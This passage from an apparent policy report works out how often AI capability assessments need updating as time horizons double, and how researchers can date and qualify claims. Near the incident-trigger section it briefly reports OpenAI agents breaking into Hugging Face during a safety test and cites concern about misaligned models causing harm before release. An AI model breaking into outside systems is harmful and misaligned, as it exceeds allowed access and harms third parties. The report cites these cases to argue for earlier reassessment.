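| Twofold | 4 months | 3.0 | 0.3 | None |
| Fourfold | 2 months | 12.0 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
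| Fourfold | 4 months | 10.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Eightfold | 2 months | 19.0 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Eightfold | 4 months | 17.0 | 8.9 | 6.8 |

With a twofold tolerance, a four-month publication lag and a doubling time of 3.6 months, no update interval is short enough to keep the assessment within tolerance. The true value is already 2.2 times the published one on the day the assessment comes out. More frequent editions would not help unless the writers also shortened the lag.

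Faster publication also saves work. At a doubling time of 3.6 months and a fourfold tolerance, cutting the lag from four months to two raises the longest acceptable interval between editions from 3.2 months to 5.2. The publisher then needs 2.3 editions a year instead of 3.75.

The lag has to include all the time since testing. In Iacono's audit, the models in published studies had a median age of 281 days, or more than nine months, and an assessment based on such studies starts out that far behind. Two doublings now take only 7.2 months, so the assessment would exceed a fourfold tolerance on its first day unless its writers also used recent results directly from testers and developers.

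The right error tolerance depends on what readers will do with the figure. Suppose a regulator would act if AI could handle 40-hour tasks. If the assessed time horizon is 10 hours, the regulator can accept a fourfold error. If it is 20 hours, the regulator can accept only a twofold error, and with a two-month lag the longest acceptable interval between updates falls from 5.2 months to 1.6. An assessment therefore needs more frequent updates as a capability approaches a level at which somebody would act.

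The rule is strict because it applies to the last day before a new edition. If readers consult an assessment evenly over its life, the average age of its evidence is L + U/2. Applying the fourfold tolerance to that average would double the longest allowed interval from 5.2 months to 10.4. That may be good enough for a general reference work, but not for a regulator who might need the figure on the last day.

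Publishers can also state the growth rate and let readers project the figure forward. Suppose an assessment gives a time horizon and a doubling time of 4.3 months, but the real doubling time is 3.6 months. After 14 months, the projection is too low by a factor of 1.55, while the original figure is too low by a factor of nearly 15. Even a projection based on the old seven-month doubling time would be too low by a factor of 3.7. Projection helps only when the trend is fairly steady, and readers need to know that the result is a forecast.

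### The cost rule

A publisher with a limited budget might instead choose the interval with the lowest total cost. Suppose that each update costs c, and that staleness costs k a month for every doubling by which the published figure has fallen behind. After t months the figure is t/T doublings further behind, so staleness is costing kt/T a month. Over an interval of U months this adds up to kU²/(2T), or an average of kU/(2T) a month. Updates cost c/U a month, so the total monthly cost is:

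c/U + kU/(2T)

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

U = √(2cT/k)

The publication lag makes the assessment less useful but does not change how often the publisher should update it, because the lag adds the same kL/T a month whatever the interval.

If an update costs $72,000 and staleness costs $7,000 per doubling per month (both figures are invented), the best interval between updates is 12 months at a doubling time of seven months, and about 8.6 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Doubling times have almost halved, but the interval falls by only 28% because it is proportional to the square root of the doubling time.

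Choosing a somewhat different interval adds little cost. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, and leaving out the cost of the lag, the publisher in this example would pay about $16,700 a month with an 8.6-month interval and $17,700 with the old 12-month one. The 5.2-month interval, which the tolerance rule sets to keep the error below fourfold, would cost about $18,900 a month, more than staying with a yearly edition.

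### Why the two rules disagree

The tolerance rule assumes that readers can't accept an error above a certain size, whatever it costs to avoid. The cost rule has no such limit and allows an error of any size if it is expensive enough to prevent. With a two-month lag, the cost rule's 8.6-month interval would let the true value reach 7.7 times the published one.

The cost rule also assumes that each doubling an assessment falls behind does the same harm. If harm instead grows with the size of the multiple, falling from two doublings behind to three does twice as much extra harm as falling from one to two. The best interval would then drop from 12 months to about 7.7, again leaving out the lag. That is closer to the tolerance rule's 5.2 months but still well above it.

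Rising test costs lengthen the interval set by the cost rule. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes an evaluation company that was asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark using unpublished software vulnerabilities. One such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company's chief executive expected to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. If the cost of an update doubled while the doubling time halved, the cost rule would leave the interval unchanged. The tolerance rule would still shorten it, perhaps so much that the publisher couldn't afford the updates.

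The cost rule suits an assessment for general readers, because a slightly old figure is only slightly less useful to them. The tolerance rule suits an assessment that supports a decision with a threshold, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. k is very hard to estimate, because it depends on what thousands of readers do with the assessment. A tolerance is easier to set, because a regulator can say what result would change its decision.

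### Measurement error, noise and tired reviewers

Both rules treat the published figure as exact on the day of the test, although measurement error can be larger than one doubling. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's confidence interval was 1.2 doublings above the central estimate. If e is the possible error in doublings, the tolerance rule becomes:

U ≤ T × (log₂(m) − e) − L

With a fourfold tolerance, a two-month lag and a doubling time of 3.6 months, an assessment with no measurement error can go at most 5.2 months between updates. An error of 1.2 doublings cuts that to less than one month. If better tests reduced the error to half a doubling, the limit would be 3.4 months. Spending on longer tasks and more timed experts may therefore improve accuracy more than spending on extra editions.

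This version of the rule is probably too strict, because it assumes that the measurement was too low by the largest plausible amount, and it may instead have been too high. But the rule does show why a twofold tolerance is currently unrealistic for a single model's time horizon, since an error of 1.2 doublings exceeds that tolerance before the evidence has aged.

A publisher that updates often can also mistake noise for progress. If editions were 1.6 months apart, the true time horizon would grow by about 36% between them, far less than the uncertainty in either measurement. Changing the tests adds more noise. A publisher that adopted METR's new tasks in January 2026 would have reported a 55% rise in GPT-5's time horizon, although the model was the same. Publishers can reduce the noise by keeping the same tests and, when the tests do change, re-running older models on the new ones.

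The second edition of the safety report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. More frequent updates shorten the wait, but noise in an update could raise a false alarm and prompt a bad early decision.

The work of writing and reviewing also limits how often an assessment can be updated. More than 30 people write the full safety report. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and readers from industry and civil society. Repeating this every 5.2 months would probably exhaust the volunteers or weaken the review. The first Key Update had 18 named writers and covered a much narrower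 subject.

New editions also need new test results. According to Axios, some outside testers now get only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Testers often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. METR skips some releases because its capacity is limited. A monthly assessment would often have to repeat the previous month's evidence.

### Does a doubling mean the same thing everywhere?

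Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way temperature does. A rise of one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but a gain of ten points on a benchmark, or one doubling of a time horizon, may be a large improvement at one point on the scale and a small one at another. If Lewis is right, a fourfold tolerance does not always represent the same amount of change in capability.

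The tolerance rule partly avoids this difficulty. It works even if some doublings matter more than others, as long as readers express their threshold on the same scale as the measurement. A regulator who cares about 40-hour software tasks can use METR's scale without knowing whether going from 20 to 40 hours is a bigger advance than going from 10 to 20. The difficulty affects the cost rule more, because k gives every doubling the same weight.

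The objection is much stronger when readers care about something the tests don't measure. METR's chart is based mainly on software tasks, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share it as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's addition of more open-ended tasks in November 2026 but thought a fuller understanding needed much more work.

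Claims about jobs have gone out of date more slowly than claims about software tasks. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the headline figures for jobs and wages had changed little despite wide use of AI. In the February 2026 edition, they still found no effect on overall employment, but they reported some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. A policymaker who needs to know about employment would gain little from a new edition whenever the time horizon doubled.

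A publisher who bases an update schedule on one chart also needs a replacement for that chart when it stops working. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. METR extended its tasks in November, but Kinniment and colleagues noted in the title of that update that the relevant capabilities were becoming harder to measure. If a test can no longer register improvement, the doubling time estimated from it will seem to lengthen, and a publisher who relied on it would update less often just as the evidence became less reliable.

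### A different interval for each kind of claim

A single update interval for a whole assessment will be too long for some claims and too short for others. The table gives intervals for claims whose pace of change researchers have measured, assuming a fourfold tolerance and a two-month lag, and includes suggestions for handling the rest.

| Kind of claim | Measured pace | Longest interval | Event that should prompt an earlier check |
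|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task that AI can handle | Doubles every 3.6 months | 5.2 months | A large gain on more than one measure |
| Price of a given benchmark score | Halves every 99 days | 4.5 months | A cheaper model with the same score |
| Longest hacking task that AI can handle | Doubles every eight months at most | 14 months at most | A new model, better tools or a serious attack |
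| Which model leads | Record broken every 52 days (median) | Too short for editions; keep a running list | Every new record |
| How AI affects users and jobs | No doubling time | About a year | A new trial or survey, or a change in how people use AI |

The 14-month interval for hacking is based on AISI's upper bound on the doubling time. If hacking ability now doubles as quickly as METR's software time horizon, the longest interval between updates is 5.2 months. A cautious publisher would use that figure until newer evidence came out.

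Many claims are either true or false and have no doubling time. For these, a publisher can limit the share that has gone stale. If a set of claims has a half-life of h months and a constant hazard, and at least a share q of them must still be current, then:

U ≤ h × log₂(1/q) − L

Suppose that 80% of an assessment's claims must still be current and the lag is two months. Claims with a half-life of three years could go 9.6 months between updates. Claims with a half-life of three months could not meet the standard at any interval, because a fifth of them would go stale in less than a month, which is shorter than the lag. These half-lives are invented, but the contrast is a good reason to keep rankings out of a yearly report.

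The two Key Updates of 2025 divided their subjects in a similar way. The first covered capabilities and the resulting risks. The second, introduced by Bengio (2025) in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covered safeguards and risk management. Neither team had to review the whole January report.

### Fixed dates or update triggers?

Updating an assessment on fixed dates makes it easier to book reviewers, plan budgets and compare one edition with the next. But a model released the day after publication could overturn the main finding, and readers would have to wait months for a correction.

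An update trigger is an event that prompts a review whatever the date. Reviewing an assessment after every new leading model would often mean reviewing it after little progress. Epoch AI lists 12 new ECI records between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, many of them barely higher than the last. A publisher could instead wait until the record has risen 5 points since the previous edition, which is roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

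The table applies several policies to that list. It assumes the publisher published the starting edition on 12 September 2024 and could release each later edition immediately.

| Policy | New editions in 21 months | Largest gap left between the published record and the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Every new record | 12 | None |
| Every gain of at least 5 points | 4 | 4.8 points |
| Every six months | 3 | 8.6 points |
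| Every gain of at least 5 points, or after six months if that comes first | 4 | 4.8 points |
| Every year | 1 | 13.4 points |

The 5-point trigger does well here because it takes only one more edition than the six-month schedule and leaves a gap a little over half as large. The yearly edition falls 13.4 points behind, which is equivalent to a more than sixfold increase in time horizon. A real publication lag would make the gaps larger, because models would keep improving while the writers worked.

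A result from one run of 12 records is sensitive to small differences. In June 2025 o3-pro came within 0.2 points of setting off the 5-point trigger, but it wasn't set off until GPT-5 came out in August. The uncertainty in a single ECI score can also be larger than 5 points. A publisher should therefore look for a similar gain on another measure before calling in the reviewers.

Adding a six-month deadline to the trigger would have moved the second edition from August to June 2025 and shifted the later ones, without requiring an extra edition in this period. The deadline is useful because claims can also go out of date without a record-setting release. Without a deadline, readers can't tell whether the publisher has checked and found no change or has stopped checking.

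Serious incidents and wider internal use of a model should also trigger an update, because some risks may arise before a public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, so an assessment that waited for the next public release would have responded late.

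METR has moved partly towards assessing on a regular schedule. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans for periodic assessments of each company as a whole, which METR would combine into assessments of the industry. Examining a company instead of a single model lets METR include internal systems and avoid starting again with every release. This approach still depends on access from the companies and on METR being free to publish its findings.

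### Schedules now in use

The safety report has fixed yearly editions with shorter updates between them. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) dates the two updates to 15 October and 25 November 2025, and the second full edition followed on 3 February 2026. Readers waited about nine months for the first update, then received three publications in 16 weeks. An update in May or June 2025 would have made better use of the same effort. The first update reported that the best 50% time horizon had risen at least 6.7 times within a year, from 18 minutes to over two hours.

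The second edition by Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and came out about two months later. If the next edition appears in February 2027, that evidence will be 14 months old by then. With a doubling time of seven months, a 14-month gap produces a fourfold error. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the error is nearly 15-fold, although the two doubling times cover different periods and tasks.

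The cutoff also left out Opus 4.5, which developers were already using. METR published its time horizon on 19 December, so the longest one available for the report was probably GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, which METR later listed at 173 minutes. If GPT-6 Astra's is now about 40 hours, the longest time horizon has grown about 14-fold since then. Some of that growth may come from METR's change of tasks, but the figures in the February edition are clearly too old to describe current software agents.

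Stanford University's AI Index is also yearly. Even with no publication lag, a capability that doubled every 3.6 months would grow tenfold between editions. This matters less for the Index's data on subjects such as investment and education, where a yearly series lets readers compare one year with another. A safety ranking of AI companies has new results twice a year, according to Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). Company policies probably change slowly enough for that schedule.

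The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* combines a fixed schedule with triggers for earlier review. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who led the work on its safety and security chapter, describe the code in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the code write a safety framework, which sets out how they will manage severe risks. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is doubt about whether it is adequate or whether they are following it.

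The code times assessments of individual models differently from updates to a developer's framework. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* describes light evaluations at chosen trigger points during development, a full risk assessment before release, and another before the developer updates its report on the model. The difference makes sense because a framework describes procedures, which may still be sound after a year, whereas a finding about a model's abilities may no longer hold after the model's next round of training.

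California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier model developers, has a similar structure. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.

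The law has much shorter deadlines for reporting accidents. According to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must also review each year whether the law's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" still fit. This review matters because models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may also become dangerous, as the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges.

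A transparency report about a developer's own new model won't show what has changed elsewhere, such as a competitor releasing a similar model that anyone can download. The yearly framework review could catch this, but up to a year late. Outside assessors can look across all companies, which is a good reason to keep independent assessments even where developers must publish their own.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on the pace of AI progress (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The company crosses it if it observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's contribution could plausibly explain the change. In its November stock-market filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

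Publishers of assessments could use a similar trigger to decide when to review the update interval. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, a fourfold tolerance with a two-month lag would allow only 1.6 months between editions. Cutting the lag to one month would allow 2.6 months.

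## How can a claim show when it needs checking?

An update schedule helps people who read a whole assessment, but most readers meet a claim on its own, in an abstract, a headline or a briefing. In April, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) repeated METR's first estimate in the present tense. METR had revised its estimates in January, and a post about the revision, *METR Time Horizons*, already called seven months the old estimate. The April headline named no period, so readers couldn't tell that it needed checking. Adding "since 2019" would have made it defensible, because METR's doubling time over that period was still between six and seven months.

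A stranger can check a capability claim if it includes:

- the exact model, with its version identifier, because two models can share a name
- the date of the test, which may be a year before publication
- the settings and tools, because either can change the result as much as a new model does
- the threshold, such as success on half of the tasks
- the event that would overturn the claim, such as one success by any public model

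### Iacono's six practices

Iacono proposes six practices for keeping a paper's claims current. Authors first state what kind of claim they are making, such as a record of one test or a ranking of current models, because this determines how much updating it will need. They then publish "Model Facts", which include the exact model (not just "ChatGPT"), the provider, the test dates, the instructions and tools the model received, its reasoning effort and the number of repeated runs.

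The third practice is for authors to add a short note when a journal accepts their paper, which they can do without running new tests. In it, they list newer models from the same family and other important changes since they stopped collecting data, and explain which conclusions these might affect. For a study of GPT-5.5 accepted in late July 2026, they would mention GPT-5.6, which came out on 9 July. They might add that the study's accuracy figures could now be too low but that its findings about users' trust probably still hold.

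For claims that are both important and likely to change, Iacono recommends a "sentinel bridge", a small retest on a successor model. The authors decide in advance which cases to rerun, choosing those most likely to change the conclusion, such as borderline or difficult questions and serious failures.

The fifth practice is to leave the original analysis unchanged and publish the retest as a dated supplement or new version, even if it reverses the conclusion. Finally, authors name a trigger or date for the next review and give the model, date and set-up in the same sentence as the score.

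Iacono followed this advice in the audit. The audit's data ends on 17 July 2026, and by 27 July Google DeepMind had announced two more models. Iacono listed them but reran nothing, because the audit's results depend on the 40 studies and how Iacono coded them, not on how well any model performs. The next review is due by 17 July 2027.

### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI, which has 13 items in version 1.2.

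| Part | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; provider and means of access; dates of testing |
| Context | The model's tier within its family and why they chose it; the kind of system the claim is about; what they compared the model with |
| Set-up | Reasoning mode; reasoning effort; tools and search; scaffolding; prompting |
| Interpretation | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusion matches the evidence |

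The minimum a paper should report, called the "Core 3", is the exact model version, the kind of system the claim is about, and whether reasoning was on. Naming the kind of system limits how far the paper can generalise. A paper that tests GPT-5.4 mini fails if it claims to describe the frontier, but can pass if it claims only to describe models in everyday use. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting the Core 3 would add about two sentences to a typical methods section.

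Medicine already has reporting guidelines for AI in clinical trials (CONSORT-AI), trial protocols (SPIRIT-AI), prediction models (TRIPOD-LLM), early tests of decision-support systems (DECIDE-AI) and studies of diagnostic accuracy (STARD-AI). TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items and 50 subitems. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, none of these guidelines applies to the most common kind of study, in which researchers give an existing model a set of tasks and score its answers. They also say the guidelines leave out details needed to identify the tested system, including its version, the test date, its reasoning mode and its tools. They would prefer to add these details to the existing guidelines and use VERSIO-AI as a separate form only for studies that no other guideline covers.

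The *GUIDE-LLM checklist* for behavioural science includes the model's version and the date of access among its core items. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, a standard for describing tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers without review if they lack the Core 3. Submission forms would ask for these details, and reviewers would check that the set-up supports the breadth of the conclusion. Funders would require the same disclosure and pay for access to models, since researchers without such funding may test older models that are free to use. Gringras and Salahshoor concede that grant conditions would not affect research done without grants.

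The rule for rejecting papers still needs work. Under the separate VERSIO-AI specification and its template, journals would reject a paper that omitted the model version or the test date, but the Core 3 does not include the date. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two. The date seems too important to leave out, because nobody can judge whether a model was at the frontier without knowing when it was tested.

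### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose that somebody wrote in early March 2026 that "AI cannot complete week-long software projects". The best evidence was METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, for which Cotra gives the confidence interval. A dated version might read:

> As of 5 March 2026, METR's highest estimate of a 50% time horizon was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6 on its January 2026 software tasks (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). METR chose the model's tools and gave it six attempts at each task. The estimate is well below a 40-hour working week, but the interval includes 40 hours, and the longest task took people only about 30 hours. This fast-ageing finding needs checking on 7 August 2026, or earlier if a tester reports a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours for a public model or METR says its tasks can no longer measure the best models.

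A complete record would add the model's exact identifier, its reasoning setting, and METR's limits on time and text. These could go in a linked entry, like those in *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of test results where each record has a link for corrections.

Writing out the details shows that the original sentence had little support. METR had no week-long tasks, and its measurement did not rule out a time horizon of a week. "Cannot" was also too strong, because a model can succeed at some tasks longer than its 50% time horizon.

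The review date comes from the expiry formula. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.74 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, the fastest of METR's January estimates, that takes 155 days. A slower estimate of 131 days per doubling would have put the review in October.

METR's 16-hour warning on 8 May would have set off the trigger about METR's tasks, prompting a check 13 weeks before the review date. The right update then would have been that METR's tasks could not show whether AI could do a week's work. In November, the results from Kinniment and colleagues overturned the claim, if the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra means a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours.

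Anyone setting a limit today has to choose a longer task, such as one that takes 160 hours, or four working weeks. That limit is two doublings away, so at 3.6 months per doubling it would be reached in late June 2027. But if the current estimate is too low by a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler found possible, the limit is only 0.8 doublings away, so mid-February 2027 is a safer review date. Nguyen and Fithian also recommend reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots that help show whether the measure is valid, especially when a test suite grows to include longer tasks.

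### Marking findings as fast- or slow-ageing

An assessment could put a similar mark beside every finding, including those in its summary. A record of a past result does not go out of date. For any other finding, the editors would ask what would have to change to make it false. The finding is fast-ageing if a new model or a better tool could be enough, and usually slow-ageing if people or institutions would have to change.

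A claim about which model ranks first also needs to name the event that should prompt a new check, such as the release of a new model. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with a score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, so the claim had to name the measure too. By November, the two leaders Hong names were newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

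| Finding | Mark | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra leads the ECI | Fast-ageing (already overtaken) | At every new record |
| None of six named models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so AI can't yet do this work | Fast-ageing | When a new model or better tools become available |
| People often get wrong health advice from AI because of how they phrase their questions | Slow-ageing | Yearly, or when products start asking more follow-up questions |
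| Claude Opus 4.6 solved a machine-learning task that Opus 4.5 had failed | Record | Only if someone finds a fault in the test |

The finding about Epoch AI's tasks combines a record with a claim about AI in general, so an editor could split the sentence and mark each half separately. The marks don't measure how strong the evidence is, since a finding from an excellent test may still go out of date quickly.

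### Would better reporting improve decisions?

Nobody has shown that either framework leads to better decisions. Iacono describes the six practices as proposals whose effect on decisions is untested. Gringras and Salahshoor do not estimate how much VERSIO-AI would narrow the gap between published tests and the best models. They plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, but note that linking any improvement to the checklist would require a separate study. Researchers could run a simpler experiment sooner by giving doctors or officials the same abstracts with and without a dated statement, then asking what they believe current models can do.

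Authors may also report the easy items and skip the informative ones. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Ko and colleagues' audit of 159 medical studies in leading journals. Almost 97% of the studies reported the model's version, but only 51% reported the date of the queries and 6% reported whether the model had web access.

### When a small retest misleads

Suppose a model fails 80 of 200 questions. Researchers rerun 20 of those failures on its successor, which answers ten correctly. The new model may have fixed half of the old one's mistakes, but the old model would also get about ten right on a second attempt if it answers these questions correctly half of the time. Researchers can check this by rerunning both models, if the old one is still available. They should also include questions the old model answered correctly, because its successor may now get some of those wrong.

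One success in a small retest can refute a claim that AI models can't do a task, but failures in a small retest do little to confirm the claim. If a new model fails all 20 cases, it could still have a success rate of up to about 14% on similar cases. Many researchers may overlook this uncertainty. Only 16% of the benchmark studies in a large review used statistical methods to compare models, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*.

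Iacono replies in part that authors should justify the number and choice of cases by the task and the stakes, not by a fixed percentage. Iacono leaves it to later research to determine whether small retests predict the results of full ones.

### How qualifiers get lost

Careful wording often disappears when other people quote a claim. According to the headline of Faisal's article, AI can now finish a week's worth of human work but still fails at judgment. The headline keeps one important qualifier but omits the model, the success rate and the kinds of task tested. A manager who read only the headline could reasonably expect AI to do any week-long job reliably if the job needs little judgment.

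The Core 3 would not prevent this, because the required details go in the methods section, and Gringras and Salahshoor worry about doctors and officials who read only the abstract. The last item on their full checklist, whether the conclusion matches the evidence, would help more, but it is not part of the Core 3. They have also built FrontierLag, a web tool that takes a paper's identifier and reports how far behind the frontier the tested model was, but it will mostly help readers who already suspect a problem.

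Iacono's dated grammar offers better protection because it puts the model and date in the same sentence as the result. A journalist reading the result will therefore see the model and date, but can still remove them.

### When testers can't see the version

VERSIO-AI calls for the exact identifier that the provider reveals, but that identifier may be imprecise. Iacono used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro through ChatGPT to help produce the audit, but could not see which build answered or whether ChatGPT passed requests to another model. Iacono's answer is to report the visible details and state which ones are hidden, while accepting that this does not remove the problem.

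Researchers can often avoid imprecise version labels by using a developer's programming interface, where they can sometimes select a dated version. But they would then be testing something different from the product most people use. For a claim about ChatGPT's users, it may be better to test ChatGPT itself, even if researchers can only label the version imprecisely.

Developers can also keep the evidence secret. Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence from METR's assessment of its research, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, but they can't check whether the hidden evidence still describes Anthropic's current systems.
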